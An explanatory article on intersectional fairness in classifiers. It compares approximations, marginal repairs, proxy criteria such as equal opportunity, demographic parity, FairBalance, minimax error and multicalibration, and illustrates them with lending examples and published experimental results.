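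Training can also create the dependence that makes marginal checks misleading. In the same three-attribute example, the classifier that met demographic parity on each attribute with an error of 10% accepts 50% of each marginal group, but its acceptance rates for intersectional groups range from 38.4% to 65.6%. They would all have been 50% if acceptances had met the independence conditions. Independence in the original data doesn't guarantee independence in the trained classifier's decisions, so a developer has to run the test on those decisions.

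### A bound that allows exceptions

Molina and Loiseau also derive a bound for attributes that are not independent, but it doesn't protect every group. They imagine drawing a prediction at random and then drawing two groups, each with a probability equal to its share of the people who received that prediction. A classifier is (ε, δ)-probably intersectionally fair if the log-ratio between the two groups' rates exceeds ε with probability at most δ. They prove that this holds for

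ε = (sum of marginal log-ratios) + 2√2 × s/√δ, where s = (σ^(2/3) + σ′^(2/3))^(3/2).

The sum uses whichever prediction makes it largest. Dividing the share of the population in a person's group by the share that independence would predict gives a ratio, and σ is the standard deviation of the log of this ratio across people. σ′ is the same calculation among people with the same prediction. When the attributes are independent, both are zero, and for δ near zero the bound is the sum of the marginal log-ratios.

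The extra term grows quickly. Suppose δ is 0.1, so the guarantee can fail for a tenth of the draws, and σ and σ′ are both 0.05, meaning roughly that group shares typically differ by 5% from what independence predicts. The term then multiplies the permitted ratio by about 3.5. Marginal ratios of 1.10 and 1.20 would guarantee only that the intersectional ratio stays below about 4.7 for most draws.

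The draws also create a problem for TPR. If the measure uses only approvals, both groups come from the people the lender approved. If the lender refuses every creditworthy member of a group, that group never enters the comparison, so the measure misses the most severe violation possible.

Molina and Loiseau propose estimating the intersectional value as the sum of the marginal log-ratios, without the extra term. They improve the estimate by combining attributes where the data allow. The lender with 80 intersections might measure sex and race together, and age and disability together, which takes 10 + 8 = 18 groups. The algorithm tries every pair of attributes, merges the pair that brings the data closest to the independence conditions, and repeats until any further merger would leave some group without enough records. With enough data, it merges all the attributes and calculates the intersectional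 value directly.

Molina and Loiseau tested these methods on 2,458,285 records from the 1990 US census, using a random forest that predicted poverty. They chose 12 of about 100 usable sets of eight attributes, drew samples of 100 to 2,000 records, and compared each estimate with the value for the full dataset. The sum of marginal log-ratios came reasonably close to the true intersectional value on average, and merging attributes improved the estimate. Smoothed direct estimates did poorly. With 2,000 records, they barely changed from one set of attributes to another, whatever the true unfairness, because eight attributes define at least 256 groups and the imaginary people added by smoothing dominated the result. The bounds, which Molina and Loiseau call "not very effective", were far above the true values.

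The census test was favourable in one respect. To keep the log-ratios finite, Molina and Loiseau used only sets of attributes for which every group received both predictions, which excluded any group that the classifier always refused. They also measured demographic parity, and a test of TPR would have had fewer records. The estimate failed on their artificial data, which had ten attributes and randomly generated rates. Each marginal rate averaged over at least 512 intersections, so the differences almost cancelled and the sum of the marginal log-ratios was close to zero, although the intersections differed widely.

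Molina and Loiseau recommend their approximation only when data are too scarce to estimate the intersections directly. They suggest that one record per group might be enough to estimate them directly, but a rate based on one person is nearly meaningless.

### Repairing one attribute and harming another

Many developers correct unfairness only on the attribute that an audit has flagged. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) measured the side effects of 11 repair methods on five datasets about income, reoffending, credit card default and healthcare use. Each dataset had two binary sensitive attributes, sex and either race or age. The researchers trained four kinds of model, repeated every experiment 20 times, and measured the gap in positive predictions, the TPR gap and the average odds difference.

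In the table, "worse" is the share of 120 scenarios in which repairing one attribute increased unfairness on the other, and "much worse" counts only statistically significant changes with a large effect. The last two columns give the results across the four intersections when the method repaired both attributes together.

| Method | What it changes | Other attribute worse | Much worse | Intersections fairer | Change in largest TPR gap |
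|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Weights of training examples | 49.2% | 2.5% | 90.0% | −22.8% |
| Disparate impact remover | Feature values | 54.2% | 1.7% | 68.3% | −3.0% |
| Meta fair classifier | Training objective | 81.7% | 69.2% | 28.3% | +66.0% |
| Adversarial debiasing | Training objective | 64.2% | 40.0% | 36.7% | +57.5% |
| Prejudice remover | Training penalty | 70.8% | 45.0% | 75.0% | −6.9% |
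| Equalised odds correction | Decisions, at random | 22.5% | 3.3% | 85.0% | −17.2% |
| Calibrated equalised odds | Decisions, at random | 37.5% | 4.2% | 61.7% | −10.0% |
| Reject option | Decisions near the cut-off | 85.0% | 68.3% | 6.7% | +39.8% |
| Fair-SMOTE | Adds artificial examples | 88.3% | 63.3% | 56.7% | −14.9% |
| MAAT | Combines two models | 29.2% | 4.2% | 98.3% | −29.2% |
| FairMask | Attribute values at prediction | 50.0% | 18.3% | 93.3% | −32.0% |

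On average, the other attribute got worse in 57.5% of scenarios, but a method with no systematic effect would make it slightly worse about half the time. The average of 29.1% for large effects is stronger evidence of harm, and five methods account for most of it. Hardt and colleagues' correction did the least harm when worsening of any size was counted, perhaps because overruling decisions at random weakens their link with every attribute.

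Chen and colleagues explain that the reject option does so much damage because it replaces uncertain decisions near the cut-off with approvals for the disadvantaged group and refusals for the advantaged one. Non-white men and white women often fall near the cut-off, since each group has one advantage and one disadvantage. Using the reject option to repair fairness by sex therefore refuses more non-white men and approves more white women, which widens the gap by race. When Fair-SMOTE balances the training data on one attribute, it can unbalance them on the other.

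They also found that side effects were less common when the advantaged values of the two attributes tended to occur together (a rank correlation of −0.64 across ten tasks). This pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin because the ten tasks come from only five datasets and all the correlations between attributes lie between −0.07 and 0.10. Two healthcare datasets also have almost identical correlations, yet fairness on the other attribute got worse in about 69% of cases on one and 50% on the other.

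Even if a positive correlation protects the other attribute, it doesn't protect the intersections. Ferrara describes a "debiasing paradox" in which being a woman and caring for children both lower salaries. Correcting for gender alone may disadvantage men who care for children, or women who don't. The same can happen in lending. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, the TPR is 60% for carers and 80% for everyone else, and 75% of creditworthy women and 25% of creditworthy men are carers. The lender then closes the gap between men and women by raising every woman's chance of approval by ten points.

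| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women who are carers | 60% | 70% |
| Women who are not | 80% | 90% |
| Men who are carers | 60% | 60% |
| Men who are not | 80% | 80% |
| Gap by sex | 10 points | 0 points |
| Gap by caring | 20 points | 15 points |
| Largest gap across intersections | 20 points | 30 points |

Both marginal gaps shrink, but the largest intersectional gap grows by half. An auditor who checked sex and caring separately would report an improvement on both.

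Other studies find side effects of very different sizes. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) cites a deep learning experiment by Sheng and co-authors that improved fairness on age by 21.05% and worsened it on a second attribute by only 1.85%. In *Talking Trees* (2025), a language model built decision trees for data on school performance. Its instructions were to protect gender, but they didn't mention that parental education was also protected. Gender bias fell, but some of the bias shifted to attributes the instructions had left out.

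### Repairing both attributes

The obvious response is to correct unfairness on all the known attributes. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, doing this for two attributes reduced accuracy only slightly more than doing it for one (by an average of 2.4%, against 2.1%). The loss in F1 score, which gives more weight to errors on the rarer label, roughly doubled from 0.8% to 1.7%.

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested seven methods for repairing fairness on two attributes together. They generally raised the approval rate, TPR and FPR of the two least advantaged intersections and lowered all three for the most advantaged one. The increases distinguish this result from the pure levelling down that earlier work had found in image and language models. But FPR rose along with TPR, so a smaller TPR gap doesn't by itself show progress towards equalised odds.

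Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025) continued this work in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, using the same five datasets, six kinds of model and seven methods. When applied to one attribute, Fair-SMOTE again increased the gap in positive predictions on the other, by 97.2% on average, and the TPR gap by 49.6%. A related method, FairGenerate, increased them by 110.5% and 37.5%. The other five methods changed the gaps on the neglected attribute by less than 4% on average, though increases in some cases may have offset decreases in others.

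Two of those five methods are versions of Correlation Tuning, which the paper introduces. It changes the training data by recording some advantaged-group members with positive labels as members of the disadvantaged group. The simpler version stops when the attribute no longer correlates with the label. It changes no other column, which may be why it has so little effect on the other attribute.

With two attributes, the simpler version repairs one and then the other, without taking the intersections into account. A second version searches for the amounts of relabelling that best balance accuracy against the intersectional gaps. Comparing the two versions is therefore almost a direct comparison of separate and intersectional repair.

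| Change in largest intersectional gap | Positive predictions | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation Tuning, one attribute after the other | −50.3% | −29.5% |
| Correlation Tuning, searching with intersectional measures | −38.5% | −34.0% |
| MirrorFair | −44.8% | −19.0% |
| FairMask | −21.3% | −32.3% |
| Fair-SMOTE | −3.2% | −17.4% |

Separate repair did better for demographic parity and only slightly worse for TPR, but every method left at least about two-thirds of the TPR gap. Xiao et al. and Chen et al. also report an intersectional version of the average odds difference, in which TPR and FPR gaps can still cancel. All these results come from two binary attributes, which give four relatively large intersectional groups and let few disadvantages accumulate. Neither study tested three or more attributes, where separate repair is most tempting.

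## Which other simpler targets are used, and what does each give up?

Constraining each attribute separately keeps the goal of equal error rates but applies it to fewer, larger groups. A developer can also keep the intersections and choose an easier goal. The table lists six such proxy criteria and the number of constraints each needs for the lender with 80 intersections, where equalised odds would need 158 equalities.

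| Target | Requirement | Size for 80 intersections |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | The same TPR in every group | 79 equalities |
| Demographic parity | The same approval rate in every group | 79 equalities |
| Equalised correlations | No covariance between score and attributes beyond what the label explains | 9 equalities, or 79 with all combinations |
| FairBalance | Equal training weight for both labels within each group | 160 weights |
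| Worst-group error | The lowest possible error in the worst-served group | 80 error rates |
| Multicalibration | Scores that match outcomes in every group | 800 averages, with ten score bands |

### Equal opportunity

Equal opportunity halves the number of constraints, from 2(K − 1) to K − 1, and guarantees only the TPR half of equalised odds.

The saving in data from equal opportunity is often smaller, because it drops the FPR and keeps the TPR, which is harder to estimate when positive labels are rare. Suppose a sample contains 500 people from one intersection, and a tenth of them have positive labels. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points for the TPR and 1.9 for the FPR.

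The FPR can then take any value. A lender with no useful information about a small group can reach a TPR of 80% by approving a random 80% of its members, which also makes the FPR 80%. If other groups have the same TPR and an FPR of 10%, future defaulters in the small group are eight times as likely as those in other groups to receive a loan they can't repay.

Equal opportunity is a reasonable choice when false positives do little harm to the people concerned. The developer also has to check which label counts as positive. In a model that predicts reoffending, Y = 1 usually means that the person reoffends. Equal TPRs then mean that the model detects reoffenders at the same rate in every group, but it can still mark people who do not reoffend as high risk more often in one group than in another. Equalising only the FPR would suit that case better and require the same number of constraints.

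### Demographic parity and base rates

Demographic parity also takes K − 1 equalities, and it needs no labels. A lender can therefore check it on every applicant, including those it refused and whose repayment nobody will ever observe. But it changes the goal. If p is a group's base rate, meaning its share of positive labels, then

approval rate = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR).

When all groups have the same TPR and FPR, the approval rates of any two groups differ by (TPR − FPR) times the difference in their base rates. Equalised odds and demographic parity can both hold only if the base rates are equal or the decisions are no better than chance.

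Base rates differ more between intersections than between marginal groups. Bell, Bynum and colleagues prove in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2022) that the largest difference can't shrink when a developer divides groups further, by the same averaging argument that applies to TPR and FPR. (The denominator of the middle term in the printed inequality is wrong and should be the sum of both group sizes.) They also measured base-rate differences on five prediction tasks from 2018 US census data.

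| Task | Largest difference by sex | By race | By race and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 4.4 points | 8.3 points | 14.8 points |
| High income | 11.4 points | 19.6 points | 29.6 points |
| Public medical coverage | 2.8 points | 17.2 points | 20.6 points |
| Residential mobility | 1.8 points | 6.1 points | 7.2 points |
| Travel time | 4.1 points | 20.6 points | 23.9 points |

Some of the increase may be noise, because Bell and colleagues used samples of the data, and the largest of many observed differences tends to be an overestimate. The lowest income figure, 21.95% for women in the residual race category, could come from just 9 people out of 41.

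On the income task, about 52% of white men and 22% of women in the residual category had a high income. A classifier with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both groups satisfies equalised odds, and marks 51% of these men and 33% of these women as having a high income. If a developer raises the women's figure to 51% to match, the classifier must wrongly mark 37% of the women who don't have a high income, even if it correctly marks every woman who does. The FPR for the men is still 20%.

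Demographic parity isn't a good substitute for equalised odds, even when groups have equal base rates. If half of each group has positive labels, a group with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% has an approval rate of 50%, and so does a group with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%. The second group's error rate is 40%, four times that of the first.

Demographic parity makes most sense when labels are missing or already reflect discrimination.

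### Covariances in place of independence

Woodworth and colleagues, who proved that training under equalised odds can take exponential time, proposed a weaker condition that makes the problem tractable for linear models. For a score R, a numerical attribute A and a label Y, it requires

cov(R, A) × var(Y) = cov(R, Y) × cov(Y, A).

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. If the score follows the label and the label is related to the attribute, the score will covary with the attribute to some extent. The condition called equalised correlations allows exactly that much covariance.

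For a linear score, the condition is a single linear equation in the model's weights. Adding it to a convex loss leaves the problem convex, so standard methods find the best solution. With squared loss, a developer can even train the model without the condition and correct it afterwards. If R̂ is the best unconstrained linear score, the best linear score that meets the condition is

R̂ − c × (A − R̂ × cov(Y, A)/var(Y)),

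where c is a number that depends only on variances and covariances. Suppose the two groups are equally large and coded +1 and −1, and so are the labels, with cov(Y, A) = 0.4 and cov(R̂, Y) = 0.5. Before the correction, the left side of the condition is 0.4 and the right side 0.2. The formula gives c = 0.26 and a new score of 1.11 × R̂ − 0.26 × A, for which both sides are 0.18. The correction loses nothing compared with imposing the condition during training, whereas the random correction for equalised odds could ruin an accurate model.

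Equalised odds implies this condition, but the converse needs strong assumptions. Woodworth and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent for linear predictors when features, attribute and label follow a joint Gaussian distribution, which sex, race and loan repayment do not. With two groups and two labels, the condition reduces to a weighted sum of two gaps in average score between the groups, one for each label. These gaps can cancel, as in the average odds difference. Suppose two groups are the same size and both labels are equally common in each. If the average scores for positive and negative labels are 0.8 and 0.1 in the first group and 0.6 and 0.3 in the second, the condition holds although the model predicts much worse for the second group. Woodworth and colleagues mention a stricter version that requires zero covariance among people with the same label. Applying it to each label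 separately takes two equations per attribute and prevents the cancellation.

Neither version detects patterns that appear only in combinations of attributes. The classifier that accepts only Black men and white women is an example. If men and Black people are coded as +1 and women and white people as −1, the product of the two codes is +1 for everyone the classifier accepts and −1 for everyone it refuses. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, so its decision (1 or 0) has zero covariance with both sex and race. Since the labels are coin flips, both conditions hold. But the covariance between the decision and the product of the two codes is 0.5, and a condition on that product would require zero.

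A developer can add the product as a further attribute, but the number of products grows quickly. M binary attributes have 2^M − 1 products, counting the attributes themselves. Ten attributes give 10 conditions on their own, 55 with all pairs, and 1,023 with every combination. Imposing all 1,023 separately for each label takes 2,046 equations, the same number as equalised odds on the full intersections. The counts match because zero covariance with every product is equivalent to equal average scores in every intersection. Stopping at pairs catches the pattern of Black men and white women but can miss a disadvantage that requires three attributes.

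The condition suits linear models and numerical attributes such as age, which then don't have to be split into bands. It constrains average scores, so a developer who turns the scores into decisions still has to check the TPR and FPR.

### FairBalance: reweighting the training data

FairBalance, the method that Yu and colleagues propose, imposes no constraint during training. It gives each person in group a with label y the weight

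(number of people in a) / (number of people in a with label y).

In the first section's loan example, 800 of the 1,000 men and 300 of the 500 women would repay. Men get a weight of 1.25 if they would repay and 5 if they would default, and women get 1.67 and 2.5. Both labels then have the same total weight within each group. The method needs 2K weights, one per cell. They can be computed with one count of the data, so the computing time grows linearly with the number of people. On the Adult income data, weighting and training took 1.2 seconds, compared with 143 seconds for Fair-SMOTE.

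The justification starts from a property of logistic regression. At the end of training, its errors balance out: the total probability that it wrongly withholds from people with positive labels equals the total that it wrongly gives to people with negative labels. If this holds within each group, then without weights

p × (1 − soft TPR) = (1 − p) × soft FPR.

For the men, p is 80%, so a soft TPR of 90% implies a soft FPR of 40%. For the women, p is 60%, and the same soft TPR implies a soft FPR of 15%. Groups with different base rates therefore can't have equal soft rates unless the predictions are perfect. Weights change the effective base rates, and Yu and colleagues prove that equalised odds requires every group to have the same weighted ratio of positive to negative labels. On their eight datasets, violations tended to be larger where the groups' base rates differed more.

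This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Yu and colleagues prove a partial guarantee when the ratio is 1:1, as in FairBalance. The equation then becomes soft TPR + soft FPR = 1 in every group, so the average odds difference between any two groups is zero on soft rates. But TPR and FPR can still differ between groups, because their gaps can cancel in that measure.

The proof also assumes that errors balance within every intersection. A logistic regression that includes sex and race as separate features balances its errors for women and for Black people, but not necessarily for Black women. Adding a feature for each intersection would balance the errors within each one on the training data.

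Yu and colleagues tested FairBalance with logistic regression, using 30 random splits per dataset. The table gives median results on new data. The average odds gap is half the difference between the highest and lowest sum of TPR and FPR.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Largest TPR gap | Largest average odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 85% → 81% | 19 → 8 points | 14 → 3 points |
| COMPAS | 67% → 66% | 23 → 7 points | 31 → 5 points |
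| Heart disease | 83% → 83% | 11 → 9 points | 8 → 7 points |
| Bank marketing | 90% → 84% | 13 → 7 points | 9 → 2 points |
| German credit | 76% → 72% | 25 → 21 points | 29 → 15 points |
| Credit card default | 81% → 69% | 4 → 17 points | 6 → 13 points |
| Student grades, Portuguese | 92% → 89% | 4 → 4 points | 5 → 6 points |
| Student grades, mathematics | 91% → 91% | 5 → 3 points | 4 → 4 points |

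FairBalance helped considerably on Adult, COMPAS and the bank data, but on the credit card data it lowered accuracy by 12 points and more than quadrupled the TPR gap in the model's decisions. The soft TPR gap, which is the quantity the theory covers, still fell from 8 points to 2. One likely reason is that about 78% of customers don't default. The unweighted model probably approved nearly everyone, which left little room for a TPR gap, and equal weights moved many more people close to the cut-off.

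An older method, Reweighing, also gives every group the same weighted ratio of labels, but uses the whole dataset's ratio. It meets the necessary condition but lacks the guarantee that comes with a 1:1 ratio. On the credit card data, it kept accuracy at 81% and reduced the TPR gap to one point. Across the eight datasets, it did better than FairBalance on the soft TPR gap but worse on average odds.

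Only four of the datasets had two sensitive attributes, so no test involved more than four intersections. With many small intersections, the weights become unstable. If six of the 600 people in a group have positive labels, each of the six gets a weight of 100, and an empty cell has no weight. FairBalance is worth trying when every cell has a reasonable number of people, since it adds almost no computation and works with any model that accepts weights. The credit card results are a good reason to compare it with Reweighing and to count actual decisions.

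### The worst group's error

The criteria so far all compare groups with one another, so they all permit levelling down. Minimax fairness, which Martinez and co-authors proposed for classification, removes that option. It chooses the model h that solves

minimise over h: the largest error(h, a) in any group a.

Minimax fairness minimises the error rate of the worst-off group. It uses one error rate per group, and the groups may overlap. In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) train such models through a game between a learner and a regulator. In each round, the learner minimises the weighted average of the groups' errors, and the regulator then raises the weights of groups with high error. The final model picks at random among the models from all rounds. If the learner solves each round's problem exactly, (log K)/(2ε²) rounds bring the worst group's error within ε of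 the best possible value, where K is the number of groups. For ε = 0.01, that is about 22,000 rounds with 80 groups and 35,000 with 1,024. Because the weights are never negative, the learner never trains on deliberately reversed labels, which can happen with methods that enforce equal rates.

No model with equal error rates across groups can give any group a lower error than a minimax model does. If the equal rate is 35%, the minimax model's highest group error is at most 35%. In the earlier example of four groups with errors of 15%, 20%, 25% and 35%, correcting the decisions for equalised odds raised every group's error to 35%. The minimax criterion would allow the original decisions to be kept. On COMPAS, with groups defined by race and by sex, Diana and colleagues found that equalising errors raised the error of even the worst-served group. Their minimax model had a worst-group error of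 about 32.5%, and some groups had errors as low as 29.5%. The method that equalised errors gave every group an error between 38% and 39%. Both sets of figures come from the training data, and both methods used approximate solvers.

That comparison concerns total error. A low worst-group error guarantees little about equalised odds, because total error mixes two kinds of mistake:

error = p × (1 − TPR) + (1 − p) × FPR.

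If half of each group has positive labels, a group with a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 40% has an error rate of 20%, and so does a group with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 0%. The problem is worse for groups with low base rates. If 10% of a group has positive labels, a classifier that rejects every member has an error rate of only 10%, so the group will seem well served.

Minimising the worst FPR alone is pointless, since refusing everyone brings it to zero. Diana and colleagues minimise overall error while capping every group's FPR. On COMPAS, the unconstrained model's worst FPR was about 37%. Overall error was 39% with a cap of 5% and 44% with a cap of zero. A developer could also cap every group's false negative rate, for a total of 2K inequalities. If every FPR and every false negative rate is at most 10%, no two groups can differ by more than ten points on either, so a model that meets these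 caps approximately satisfies equalised odds, but there may be no such model available.

A related option is to treat each cell as a separate group and minimise the error in the worst cell. Refusing everyone no longer helps, because it produces a 100% error in every cell with positive labels. *OxonFair* (2024), which presents a toolkit for enforcing fairness measures, explains that when ordinary training already achieves the lowest worst-group error, minimax methods find solutions indistinguishable from those of ordinary training. Including the label in the group definitions avoids this, because lowering the error for one label usually raises it for the other.

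With many intersections, the worst group may be one whose outcomes are hard to predict from any available data. Once its error can't fall further, the criterion only requires the other 79 groups to stay below that level. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) points out that models with the same worst-group error can treat the other groups very differently. It proposes minimising the worst error, then the second worst, and so on. Diana and colleagues offer a simpler tie-break, which is to choose the model with the lowest overall error among those that stay under the limit.

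Small cells are a problem here too, because the precision of the guarantee for new data depends on the smallest group, and the regulator will raise the weight of any group whose error is high by chance. Minimising the worst error makes most sense where false positives and false negatives both hurt the person concerned, as in medical diagnosis, and where worse predictions for one group would help nobody.

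### Multicalibration

A score is calibrated if it can be read as a probability: among people with a score of 70%, 70% have positive labels. *Multicalibration*, which *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced, requires this within every group g of a chosen class, for every score v:

P(Y = 1 | score = v, person in g) ≈ v.

The groups may overlap, and there may be too many to list. The original algorithm looks for a group and a score at which the prediction is wrong, corrects it, and searches again. For example, if only 60% of the Black women with a score of 70% repay their loans, it lowers their score to 60%. The 2017 paper proves that any collection of large groups has a suitable predictor that is only slightly more complex than the rules that define the groups. With 80 intersections and ten score bands, there are 800 averages to get right, so each can have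 less data behind it than each of the 160 cells of equalised odds.

#### The conflict with equal error rates

If a group's scores are calibrated, its average score equals its base rate p. Splitting that average by label gives

p × (1 − average score for Y = 1) = (1 − p) × average score for Y = 0.

This is the equation behind FairBalance. Two groups with different base rates can't both satisfy it and have the same average score for each label, unless every score is exactly right. FairBalance prioritises equal error rates, so its scores are no longer probabilities. With soft true and false positive rates of 80% and 20%, a group with a base rate of 22% gets an average score of 33%.

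A similar conflict affects the decisions. Let precision be the share of approved people whose true label is positive. Bell and colleagues start from a formula that holds in every group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR.

In the income example, with base rates of 52% and 22%, a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both groups give precisions of 81% and 53%, so a positive prediction is much less reliable for the second group. If the developer makes precision 80% in both groups and keeps the TPR at 80%, the FPRs become 22% and 6%. Intersections have larger base-rate differences than marginal groups, so they worsen this conflict between equal error rates and equal precision.

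Bell and colleagues argue that the conflict matters less when small differences are acceptable. They counted the combinations of FPR, false negative rate and precision that stay within five points across two groups. They found many when the groups' base rates differed by 10 points, and sometimes when they differed by 20. They then took 32 pairings of a task and an attribute, and looked for sets of people a classifier could select while keeping all three measures within 20% of a reference group's. They found such sets for all but three pairings. On the income task, these sets existed at every selection rate for sex alone, at rates from 5% to 50% for race, and at rates from 5% to 35% for race and sex together. On two other tasks, the range of workable selection rates was wider for intersectional groups, possibly because the reference group changed.

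These results show that the numbers can be compatible, but not that training can find a model that achieves them, because the search chose people using their true labels.

#### Calibrated scores as a starting point

Calibrated scores need not be the final product. Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, use them as input for a later fairness correction. Their rule for false positives approves a person when the score exceeds

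(1 + S)/(2 + S), where S = Σ λ(g) × (membership of g − β(g)).

Here membership is 1 or 0, β(g) is the share of all true negatives who belong to g, and λ(g) is an adjustable number for each group. The rule has this form when 2 + S is positive. Suppose women make up half of the true negatives and Black people a fifth, and the lender sets λ to 0.2 for women and 0.3 for Black people because their FPRs are too high. The cut-off is then 57% for Black women, 53% for Black men, 51% for white women and 46% for white men.

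Two numbers determine four cut-offs. In general, k overlapping groups need k numbers, while separate cut-offs for each intersection would need up to 2^k. But the rule covers only the k listed groups. A lender who wants equal FPRs across all 80 intersections must list all 80, which again requires 80 numbers. The main proofs also cover only the false positive half of equalised odds, and they weight each gap by group size.

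The correction uses scores instead of labels. If the lender approves 100 people in a group with an average score of 80%, the algorithm counts 20 false positives. If only 70 of them would repay, there are really 30, and the correction uses the wrong count. Multicalibration limits such errors within each group. It also addresses a failure found by Woodworth and colleagues, in which a model relied on group membership and ignored the credit record. A score of 95% for everyone in the favoured group is wrong for members with bad records, only 68% of whom repay. If people with bad records were one of the groups in the class, the scores would have to reflect the credit record.

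Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that the corrected classifier is nearly as accurate as the best fair model in a given class, if the scores are multicalibrated for the groups, the models and certain combinations of them. The extra error is at most 5α + 4√α, where α is the permitted calibration error. This limit is 45 percentage points at α = 0.01 and about four points at α = 0.0001. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, note that the data required by the original algorithm typically grow as 1/α⁴. The guarantee is therefore far from practical for a lender.

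In practice, the correction can work without multicalibration. Globus-Harris and colleagues applied it to ordinary boosted decision trees, whose scores had not been multicalibrated, using Pennsylvania census data with groups by gender and by race. The largest weighted FPR gap was 0.0098, just within the limit of 0.01, with an error of 19.9%. The experiment does not show how much multicalibration would add. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) tested ordinary calibration before a fairness correction, including one for equalised odds. In many cases calibration improved fairness, accuracy or both, but not consistently across datasets, models and criteria.

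Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each. On tabular data, the kind lenders use, the algorithms didn't reduce the worst group's calibration error below that of normally trained simple neural networks. They helped more with large image and language models and with models that were initially badly calibrated. They were also very sensitive to their settings, and simpler methods such as isotonic regression, which adjusts all scores with one rising curve, sometimes did nearly as well. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the algorithms repeatedly rounding predictions to a fixed set of values.

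Newer methods have made multicalibration more practical. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) describe an algorithm that needs no list of protected groups and that Meta uses in hundreds of production models. They report that it often improves other performance measures.

Multicalibration is most useful when several decisions depend on the same score, or when the fairness requirement may change. A lender that trains a model to meet one fairness tolerance has to retrain it if a regulator tightens that tolerance. Globus-Harris and colleagues argue that a lender with a multicalibrated score only has to recompute the cut-offs.
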